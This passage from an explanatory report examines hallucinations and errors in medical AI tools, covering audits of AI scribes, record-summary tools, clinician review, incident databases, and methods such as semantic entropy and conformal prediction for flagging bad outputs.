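- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six had such gaps in both.

The auditors counted wrong drugs separately from hallucinations, but the broader definition used here includes both. By that definition, between 12 and 20 of the systems hallucinated, depending on how many made both kinds of error. Some notes stated "no masses found", although nobody had discussed masses in the recordings. A later doctor could conclude that a colleague had checked for lumps.

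The accuracy of the notes counted for only 4% of the procurement score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a bidder could get zero for it and still reach the 371 of 530 points needed for approval. Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' advice to give accuracy more weight, but it agreed to set minimum scores in future.

The vendors generated their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. They could still have processed a recording several times and submitted the best note, though the audit does not allege that any vendor did. This would help a vendor whose system's output varied between runs. If a system wrote the wrong drug in half of its runs, five runs would have a 97% chance of producing at least one note with the right drug. The auditors recommended live demonstrations, which Supply Ontario said it would consider.

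The responsible minister replied, correctly, that the errors arose in testing. The recordings involved no real patients, and no doctor corrected the notes before the evaluators saw them, so the test can't show how many wrong drugs reached a medical record or whether any patient was harmed. Two recordings are also too few to estimate an error rate, since a system that failed one of them could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

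The reply is less reassuring about the products themselves. If most of the approved systems got a drug wrong in a test their makers knew about, safety depends on doctors catching such errors. Under the guidelines, Ontario's doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

### Three tools that read patient records

Other products search or summarise a patient's existing record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a chat window that Stanford built into its electronic records. Duke University's health system built a similar tool, Scout, which links each claim to its source in the record. Its developers, Gao, Balu and colleagues, report on it in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. The third tool comes from Epic, a leading supplier of hospital record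 software. Mount Sinai researchers evaluated it across seven hospitals in an August 2026 preprint, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the results.

| | ChatEHR (Stanford) | Scout (Duke) | Epic's tool (Mount Sinai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 1,075 trained users, 23,000 sessions | 213 pilot users, 6,641 queries | 706 summaries of 445 patient encounters |
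| Outputs judged | 719 summaries | 70 outputs from a trial | 671 summaries |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Automated detector |
| Claims with no support in the record | 0.73 per summary | 0.38 per output | – |
| Claims that contradict the record | 1.60 per summary | 0.34 per output | – |
| All hallucinations | – | – | 11.79% of claims |

The Stanford and Duke teams use "hallucination" only for unsupported claims and call contradictions "inaccuracies". Half of the ChatEHR summaries contained at most one error of either kind. The Stanford team reviewed errors from an earlier pilot by hand and found that most involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory results, or who had done what. Some summaries also got the overall plan wrong, for example by confusing tests for a lung problem with tests for a heart problem.

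Scout's figures come from set tasks in a trial, so they don't measure how often it made errors when answering the 6,641 queries staff submitted during the pilot.

In the Mount Sinai study, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 individual claims. The headline, that the tool hallucinates 12% of the time, is easy to misread as 12% of summaries. Each summary contained about 60 claims, so the average summary had about seven flagged ones. If the detector was right, summaries without any hallucination may have been rare.

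The Epic tool also used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes on average. This makes omissions more likely, although hospital notes often repeat one another, so the tool could skip some without losing information. Of 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning, although new entries in the record might explain some of the differences.

As with the earlier tests of medical text, these rates don't rank the tools, because the units and the judges differ.

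### When the automated judge is wrong

Thousands of summaries are too many to check by hand, so all three teams used software to look for errors. At Duke, GPT-4.1 split each output into claims, compared each claim with the patient's chart and flagged any that the chart did not support. Gao and colleagues then checked every claim in five of the outputs by hand.

| | Chart supported the claim | Chart did not support the claim |
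|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted it | 170 | 0 |
| Judge flagged it | 11 | 6 |

The judge flagged 17 of the 187 claims (9.1%), but the team found only six (3.2%) to be unsupported. Two of those six were factually correct and lacked only a proper citation. The real errors included outdated information and symptoms entered in the wrong list. In several of the 11 false alarms, the judge missed the correct evidence that Scout had cited. In others, it flagged a rewording as an error.

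When correct claims greatly outnumber errors, a judge that makes few mistakes can still raise mostly false alarms. This one wrongly flagged only 11 of 181 supported claims, or about 6%, but the sample contained only 6 unsupported claims, so most of its flags were wrong. It was still useful for screening, since it missed no errors in the sample and left a person only 17 claims to check. However, it was a poor way to measure the error rate, because it flagged nearly three times as many claims as were actually unsupported.

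The five outputs are a small and atypical sample, with more than three flags each, compared with an average of 0.7 across all 70 outputs. The share of false alarms at Duke therefore can't be used to correct the figures from the other hospitals, though those figures may have a similar problem.

Stanford's judge used a version of the same method, comparing each passage of a summary with up to 200 excerpts from the record. It could wrongly flag a true statement if the search missed the relevant excerpt. Shah and colleagues describe the kinds of error they found by hand but give no figure for false alarms.

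At Mount Sinai, the detector's labels matched physicians' labels on all but nine of 295 claims from five summaries (96.95%). If the detector flagged 12% of those claims, or about 35, and all nine mismatches were false alarms, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong and the true hallucination rate would be about 9% rather than 12%.

Feedback from users can't replace these checks. Scout's users rated only 4.2% of its responses, and about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any feedback.

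### What reviewers catch and what they miss

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes. If the bias is strong, a doctor's signature on an AI draft gives patients little protection. In a survey at Mount Sinai, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the Epic tool's output with little verification.

NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested how well doctors improve AI drafts under time pressure. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), an Epic tool wrote a second version of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay, for each of 100 admissions. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) spent ten minutes reading each patient's record, then had three minutes to improve each version without knowing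 whether a doctor or the AI had written it.

On average, the residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. In 52 of 200 ratings, they judged that the doctor-drafted version had fewer false or invented statements. They favoured the AI-drafted version in 19 and saw no difference in 129. In most of the 52 ratings, they judged the difference to be slight. The edited AI versions were more complete.

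The Becker's Hospital Review article *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. But they saw the drafts only after the residents had edited them, so the residents had left these errors uncorrected.

Automation bias, which Small warns about in the article, is one possible reason. However, the residents did not know which text came from a machine, so deference to AI as such can't explain the result. Fluent writing may have made false statements more convincing, or the AI drafts may have started with more errors than anyone could fix in three minutes. The study did not count errors before the editing, so it can't separate these explanations. Nor can it show whether the residents edited less because the drafts were better or because they missed more errors.

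The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not process the notes from a whole hospital stay at once, so it wrote summaries of summaries. This often muddled the order of events. Newer models don't need this workaround. NYU Langone and Epic, which employed some of the researchers, have since added links from each fact in a draft to the original note.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial that tracked specific errors through clinician review. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to receive either standard discharge documents or ones that an AI model had drafted and a clinician had reviewed. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

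| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) |

A doctor who has just seen the child will probably notice a symptom that nobody mentioned. A wrong expansion of an abbreviation is harder to spot because it replaces something the doctor did write. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so most of them were not simply signing without reading, but they still left errors in the text.

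The assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. That is encouraging, but 58 AI-drafted records are too few to rule out rare serious errors. If 5% of AI-drafted records had a serious error, a sample of 58 would still contain none about one time in 20.

Reviewers also correct overconfidence. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI scribes' drafts with the final notes clinicians saved. In the passages they rewrote, clinicians added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. The earlier consultation note needed this kind of correction, because the draft listed "Peptic ulcer disease" without "possible". But a study of rewritten passages can't show how many overconfident statements clinicians left unchanged.

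Doctors' impressions are a weak substitute for checking the text. In a 10-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received AI drafts of hospital courses that they could use, edit or ignore. According to TechTarget, more than 65% of clinicians believed the drafts saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. According to epocrates, the researchers concluded that such tools may carry minimal safety risk. However, the physicians also reported the safety outcomes, and they could not report errors they had missed.

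Careful review takes time, which reduces the benefit of having a draft. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, doctors who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster on average than doctors who wrote their own, but the true effect could be anything from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost. A hospital that expects large time savings may therefore be expecting its doctors to check drafts less carefully.

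Users don't always trust AI output too much. In Scout's randomised trial, 20 clinical staff completed tasks with either Scout or the ordinary record system alone. With Scout they took about six minutes per task instead of nearly ten, but rated their own performance slightly lower. Senior physicians who scored the work without knowing which method had produced it found no loss of quality. The trial required participants to verify their work, and busy staff may check less carefully when they don't have to.

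### Errors in notes written by people

Doctors also leave things out of their notes, copy old text forward and write down the wrong drug. A hospital deciding whether to use AI drafts therefore needs to know how those drafts compare with the notes its staff already write.

In an early comparison, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers scored AI notes lower than physicians' notes for both correctness and patient safety. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), a later study in the Netherlands, compared 292 pairs of summaries and found that the unedited AI versions and the physicians' versions were similarly correct. According to JUCM, physicians in a South Korean emergency department wrote notes that scored higher for correctness with AI help than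 without it.

| Study | What the AI group contained | Correctness or accuracy, AI group | Correctness or accuracy, people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency handoff notes | AI-generated notes | 4.52 out of 5 | 4.90 out of 5 |
| Mehri and colleagues | Unedited AI drafts | Median 5 out of 5 | Median 5 out of 5 |
| South Korean emergency notes | AI drafts edited by physicians | 4.38 out of 5 | 4.20 out of 5 |
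| Gao and colleagues | Work by staff using Scout | 0.20 points higher on a 10-point scale (not significant) | – |

Scores like these can hide a minority of bad documents. The Dutch reviewers gave most of the physicians' and AI summaries top marks for correctness. But when Mehri and colleagues asked the reviewers whether they would trust each summary in routine care, both trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI ones. Both rejected nine AI summaries, or 3.1%. The AI summaries were unedited drafts, and the hospital now requires doctors to review and edit them.

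Physician review does not always improve an AI draft. In the South Korean study, the AI drafts scored 4.34 for completeness before physicians edited them and 4.23 afterwards. A hospital should therefore compare the edited notes with both the AI drafts and the notes that doctors write alone.

Most of these studies report quality scores rather than error counts, so they can't show whether a doctor's note contains more or fewer false statements than the average ChatEHR summary, in which Stanford's judge found 2.33. Shah and colleagues did not report this figure for doctors' summaries. A fair comparison would apply one checking method to both kinds of summary for the same patients, have people verify the flagged claims, and record how serious each error was.

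## Incident reports: what harm has been recorded

Doctors and journalists have documented cases in which someone acted on an AI product's output and a patient was called for needless screening or became seriously ill. Neither these cases nor official databases show how often such harm happens. The databases have no category for hallucinated or inconsistent output, and many of their AI reports concern specialised devices such as glucose meters.

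### A false diagnosis in a London patient's record

A healthy man in his mid-twenties who had never had diabetes received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that the diabetes diagnosis came from a summary in the man's medical record. The record listed the summary as generated by Annie, a tool from Anima Health that helps general practices process incoming documents.

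The summary left out the man's recent hospital visit for severe tonsillitis. Instead, it described chest pain and breathlessness attributed to probable heart disease, and listed type 2 diabetes and several drugs with their doses. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital" on Care Road in "Health City".

According to a National Health Service (NHS) representative, the employee who checked the summary noticed the mistakes and started to correct them, but was distracted and saved the original version. That entry presumably led to the screening invitation. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test the next day. The patient had a brief scare and no reported injury. However, a doctor treating him in an emergency could have relied on the false drug list.

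The NHS representative called this a one-off human error, which explains how the summary entered the record but not why the software invented a patient history. Unlike many reviewers in the trials described earlier, this reviewer noticed the errors, so better vigilance alone would not have prevented the incident.

A foundation model was probably involved, but this is unconfirmed because Nolan does not name the model behind Annie. The address looks like placeholder text. The software may have failed to read the hospital's letter, and the model may then have written a typical one, as models did in the mirage experiments. An investigator would need the original file and the tool's logs to check this.

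### Errors that patients found themselves

Patients told their local Healthwatch groups that AI scribes were causing errors in medical records, which prompted the national watchdog to study the tools, according to Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes four of the cases it collected:

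- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient received a diagnosis that the result contradicted.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

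The Next Web treats these as transcription errors, not hallucinations. By this report's definitions, the migraine case is an omission and the other three are hallucinations. The article does not identify the scribes or their models, and it does not report that any of these patients took a wrong drug.

*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports a separate case in which a patient who had agreed to AI transcription found a medical letter saying she had used psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never taken.

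Cases collected this way probably over-represent errors that patients can recognise. A woman can tell if a note wrongly says she has taken psychedelic mushrooms, but she may not notice if it gives the wrong grade for her heart murmur. Patients also can't report errors in notes they never read.

### Bromide in place of table salt

The clearest injury comes from a case with only weak evidence that an AI model hallucinated. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became more paranoid and began to see and hear things that were not there. After he tried to leave, the hospital held him involuntarily for psychiatric care.

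The patient had bromism, or bromide poisoning. For three months he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. His blood bromide was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable without antipsychotic medication two weeks after he left.

The man said he had consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride. His doctors had no access to the conversation, but they inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, both of which run on foundation models. They think the answer he read was probably about another use of the chemicals, such as cleaning, in which case it may have been true. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide, with a note that context mattered. It contained no specific health warning and no question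 about why they wanted to know.

That test shows that the model could produce such an answer, but not what it told this patient. If he received a similar answer, the model failed by omitting a warning or question, not by inventing a fact. No clinician reviewed the output before it reached him. OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

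### What medical-device reports count

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause one if they happened again. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE.

Three publications each give a count of reports about AI devices: *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, and Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

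| Source | AI devices examined | Reports found | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 (2010–2023) | 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries, 2 deaths |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 489 | 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries, 1 death |
| Reuters | 1,357 | At least 1,401 (2021–October 2025) | At least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming |

The totals differ partly because the teams used different lists of devices, and none is a count of hallucinations. In Babic and colleagues' data, 594 of the 943 reports came from two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, neither of which is a foundation model.

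The labels are also unreliable. Both deaths in that dataset involved users of the glucose meter, but the relatives who reported them gave no reason to think the meter was responsible. One report classified as an injury involved a false negative from a heart scan analysis, which the manufacturer traced to a human analyst's mistake. Two reports about a patient-monitoring system were classified only as malfunctions because nobody was seriously harmed, although the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Every report lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date.

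Inconsistent outputs are even harder to find in MAUDE than false ones. Babic and colleagues point out that if a device gives very different results for two similar patients, someone has to compare the patients to notice, but the reporting rules deal with one event at a time. Wrong probabilities are hard to detect for a similar reason. A device that gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease may be working correctly even if the patient turns out not to have it. Only results from many patients can show that its probabilities are wrong.

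A device without reports isn't necessarily safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). They found no reports or notices for 826 of the devices, but manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. For 26 devices, a report or notice mentioned a problem with the output, a category that could include an ordinary wrong reading.

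Many AI scribes may never appear in such databases. According to The Next Web, guidance that the UK regulator published in August 2026 does not count software that only transcribes speech as a medical device, though software that suggests a diagnosis may count as one. A scribe that invents a Prozac instruction could therefore harm a patient without triggering a device report.

### Reporting systems built for AI

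ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI errors in August 2026. Hospitals and clinicians can report a wrong output even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and shares its findings with whoever submitted it. By mid-November, ECRI had begun to receive AI reports and had won an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

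ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Like Kim and colleagues' survey, this one counts people who noticed errors, not errors per use. Those who were unsure may have seen errors without recognising them, and a reporting system would miss those errors.

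The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI incidents. It classifies the Ontario scribe audit as an incident involving physical injury, but the audit used simulated recordings, and the monitor's entry, *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations*, identifies no injured patient. AI software wrote the explanation for the classification, and the OECD warns that the monitor's information does not represent its official views. Anyone using the monitor to count injuries would have to read the underlying articles first.

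### Surgical guidance and robots

Reuters also investigated TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller announced that it had added machine learning to the system. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including, by November 2025, injuries to at least 10 people. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly gave the wrong location for an instrument.

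Two patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their strokes. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. The FDA reports are unconfirmed and do not establish a cause. The rise in reports is also weak evidence that the AI caused harm, since it could reflect more operations or greater willingness to report.

Reuters describes TruDi's software as machine learning that identifies parts of the anatomy and plans a path between two points. Nothing in that description suggests a foundation model, and the surgeon moves the instruments. The case shows how a wrong position could injure someone, but it is not evidence of how often vision-language-action models make that mistake.

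None of these sources can show how often robots run by foundation models injure people. MAUDE and ECRI's network cover healthcare, so an accident with a warehouse robot would normally fall outside both. The OECD monitor would include it only if the press reported it. Even then, an accident report might record that an arm hit a worker but not whether the model misidentified an object or planned correctly and the arm lost its grip.

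Finding no robot injuries in these databases would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Much of the published testing takes place in simulation, where nobody can get hurt. Robots in everyday use could provide better evidence, but only if their operators published how many hours the robots worked near people, along with any injuries and near misses.

### Why reports don't give a rate

Counts of incident reports can't show which product is safer unless researchers also know how often each product was used and what share of its harmful errors was reported. Suppose AI scribe A has ten reports of harmful errors from a million consultations and AI scribe B has two from ten thousand. B's reported rate is 20 times higher. But if clinicians report 5% of A's harmful errors and 50% of B's, the true numbers are 200 and 4, and B's true rate is only twice A's.

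That share may be very small. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that more than 95% of the adverse events documented in medical records are missing from official reports. The estimate covers medical care in general, so it can't be used to calculate the true number of AI incidents from the number reported. AI errors could be reported even less often, because a clinician has to notice that a statement is false and know that software wrote it. The London patient could trace his false diagnosis because Annie's name was on the entry. If a doctor had copied the diabetes line into a new note without the name, it would have looked like the doctor's own mistake.

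Investigators may also lack the evidence to work out what happened. The doctors who treated the bromism patient had no chat log. In the TruDi lawsuits, a court order kept the surgeon's records from reporters.

Asking the model again can only partly replace a missing log. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 5% of runs, an investigator who repeats the question ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it. The investigator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Both figures assume that the supplier still offers the same version of the model and that the investigator knows everything the patient typed earlier in the conversation.

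Deterministic replay would remove the variation between runs, but only if someone saved the inputs and settings it depends on. A hospital that wants to investigate errors should therefore save these automatically, along with the original draft and the version the clinician signed. A robot's operator should also log the commands sent to the motors.

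## Trials of methods that detect a bad output before it is used

A detector gives each output a score and holds back the suspicious ones, so a person can check them or a robot can stop. Some detectors catch most failures on tasks like those used to tune them, but they usually do worse on new tasks. Methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers also miss any error the model makes every time.

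### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues presented it as a way to detect hallucinations in their 2024 paper on confabulations. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. "Hold the drug" and "pause the drug" form one group.
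3. Calculate the share of answers, $p_i$, in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

5. Flag the question if $H$ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a model answers the blood-thinner question ten times. Six answers mean "restart today", three mean "hold for a week" and one means "switch to another drug". Then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

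The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. The decision entropy described earlier used base 2, which would give 1.30 bits here. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score 2.30, and ten identical answers would score 0, even if all ten were wrong.

### Errors that repetition misses

The earlier test of care-seeking advice suggests how often consistent errors would go undetected. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong all ten times on about four-fifths of the cases it ever got wrong. Semantic entropy could flag these cases only if the wrong answers differed from one another. The share was about a sixth for o4-mini-high, so a detection rate measured on one model may not apply to another. GPT-4.5's advice never varied, so a disagreement check would have flagged nothing.

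The same problem occurs with medical images. In one of Vohra's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 answered melanoma 94 times out of 100 when the picture of a mole was missing. The semantic entropy of those 100 answers would be between 0.23 and 0.33 nats, depending on how the other six grouped, far below the 0.90 of the blood-thinner example. Removing or replacing the image is a better test here than repeating the question.

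High entropy doesn't always mean hallucination either. The three-to-two splits in the bleeding-ulcer case would score 0.67 nats, but doctors disagree about that decision too. A flag would still be useful if it led a doctor to think about the choice.

Disagreement checks also withhold correct answers. The abstention safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested cost Gemini 3 Pro about one correct answer in seven.

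Detection by sampling transfers poorly to robot movements. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that groups ten sampled movements and measures the entropy of the groups. With OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 55% on tasks like those used to tune the detector and 57% on new ones. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. One likely reason for the low scores is that the samples may follow different routes that are all good.

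### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Any score needs a threshold for deciding which outputs to flag. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using past cases with known correct answers. It guarantees a limit on the average error rate if the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference.

Suppose a hospital has 99 such calibration cases and accepts a 10% error rate. For each case, the score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. The hospital sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

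$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration cases and $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. If a new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score.

If that score is 0.8, the software keeps every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. The kept answers include the right one in 90% of new cases, on average across possible calibration sets. For a particular calibration set of 99 cases, the true rate will usually be between 85% and 94%.

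Small calibration sets can make a detector's threshold unreliable. Calibrating for a 5% error rate requires at least 19 cases, and with 20 the threshold is the highest score among them. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) calibrated robot monitors on 20 successful runs in *VLA-FAIL* and warn that a single outlier can raise the threshold enough to make a monitor miss many failures. On one block-handling task, one of their detectors caught only 3% of failures at the calibrated threshold, although its scores separated failures from successes reasonably well.

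### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for keeping an option. The robot acts if only one option meets the threshold and asks if several do.

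For example, a person tells the robot to put the cup in the dishwasher when there are two cups on the table. The model assigns a probability of 0.50 to the blue cup, 0.35 to the red cup, 0.10 to a plate and 0.05 to anything else. Only the two cups meet the threshold of 0.2 described above, so the robot asks which one the person means. If only the blue cup were there and the model gave it 0.90, the robot would pick it up without asking.

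The guarantee means that the set contains the right option 90% of the time, not that 90% of the robot's unaided actions are right. If the robot acts alone on half of its tasks and all the errors fall there, 20% of those actions will be wrong. The robot will also act without asking if its model gives 0.95 to the wrong cup. A poor model can satisfy the guarantee by producing large sets, but the robot will then ask about almost everything, which makes it safe but not very useful.

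KnowNo chooses between written options, not movements. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) cites two later methods, INSIGHT and UPS, that use uncertainty signals inside vision-language-action models to request help or change the robot's course.

How well a monitor detects failures depends on how it combines these signals over time. OpenVLA outputs movements as tokens, so its uncertainty at each step is easy to calculate. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging this uncertainty over a whole run did no better than guessing at detecting failures on long simulated tasks. The probability that a failed run had a higher average than a successful one was 0.468, where guessing would give 0.5.

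Suppose a failed run has an entropy of 0.5 for 190 steps and 3.0 for the ten steps in which the robot fumbles its grasp. Its average is 0.625, lower than that of a successful run that stays at 0.7. Tang and colleagues instead average over short windows and keep the highest average, which would be 3.0 for the failed run. Using the highest entropy at any single step didn't work, because successful runs also contain brief, harmless spikes.

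### When the hospital or the room changes

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A hospital might calibrate a system to a 10% error rate on X-rays from its main department, then use it with portable machines on the wards. The right answer could then fall outside the prediction set for 25% of ward patients. The hospital couldn't detect this from the calculation itself. It would have to establish the right answers for a sample of ward patients and check how often the sets contained them.

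*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 simulated robot trials that used conformal thresholds to limit false alarms. On tasks similar to those used for calibration, the false-alarm rate stayed within the target in 57% to 71% of trials, depending on the target. These results do not breach the guarantee, which covers only the average rate. On new tasks, the rate stayed within the target in at most 21% of trials.

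A stricter proposed procedure, Learn-then-Test, looks for a threshold that meets targets for both false alarms and early detection with 90% confidence, and returns none if the data cannot support one. When it did return a threshold, the false-alarm target held on new tasks in 40% to 86% of trials. But for most targets it returned none in four to seven of the 14 trials, so those percentages rest on few trials and leave out the ones where calibration was hardest. Returning no threshold is still useful, because the operator learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

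### Monitors that watch a robot move

Gu, Ju and colleagues introduced SAFE, a widely used baseline, in 2025. It trains a small network to recognise failure from the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. The network learns from recordings of successful and failed runs, and SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure. Those labels are often wrong, because the robot may perform some steps correctly before it fails. Park and colleagues give the example of a robot that grasps a carrot correctly and fails only when placing it in a bowl.

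Hide-and-Seek, a detector tested by its developers, learns which steps best distinguish failed runs from successful ones. On a physical arm handling cubes, it had a balanced accuracy of 96.6% on familiar tasks and 91.4% on new ones, compared with 99.2% and 79.7% for one version of SAFE. These results are averages over thresholds meant to allow false alarms on 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs, rates that would frequently interrupt work in a factory.

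Lee and Har developed a detection method that needs no recorded failures. They make four copies of a model, add small random changes to each copy's weights, and give the original and the copies the same starting noise. If training has taught the model what to do in a scene, all five should plan similar movements. Disagreement suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. Across 12 groups of altered simulated tasks, the chance that a failed run had a higher disagreement score than a successful one averaged 0.866, compared with 0.814 for ordinary sampling.

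Both methods did worst on one group of tasks with moved objects. Sampling scored 0.484, no better than guessing, and the altered copies scored 0.640. A robot that repeats memorised movements may be making the same kind of consistent error as a model that repeats a wrong answer.

Lee and Har also recorded 50 runs on a physical robot arm trained to pick up a green cup but tested with a black one. Their method had a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 90.8% for a simpler detector of unfamiliar images and states. They scored all the methods afterwards from the recordings, so no alarm stopped the arm.

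Three other monitors are worth comparing in more detail.

| | Lyu and colleagues | Seligmann and colleagues | Podolinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | How far the model's internal state is from its state in normal runs | A similar distance, plus disagreement between successive plans | A network trained on internal states before a failure |
| Failures caught | 60% in simulation | 33–100% on physical tasks | Varies with the threshold |
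| False alarms | 0.9% in simulation | 0–33% on physical tasks | Varies with the threshold |
| Warning time | Before a protective stop in 16 of 20 physical trials | Measured only as part of a combined score | Counts an alarm as early if it comes no later than the failure |
| Physical test | One arm, six tasks | Six tasks | One arm, eight tasks |

SentryVLA, Lyu and colleagues' system, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

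$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers that describes the model's internal state, $\mu$ is its average in normal runs, and $\Sigma$ describes how those numbers usually vary together. When $z$ is a single number, the distance is how many standard deviations it is from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3.

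In 600 simulated runs, the monitor flagged 156 of 259 failures and 3 of 341 successes. It also flagged all 65 runs that had reached an unsafe state. The false-alarm rate was low by design, because the formula for setting the threshold gave false alarms twice the weight of detections. The tasks were also favourable to the monitor. In a separate comparison, the chance that a failure scored higher than a success was 0.97 on new tasks from the same group, but only 0.58 on tasks that tested spatial relations.

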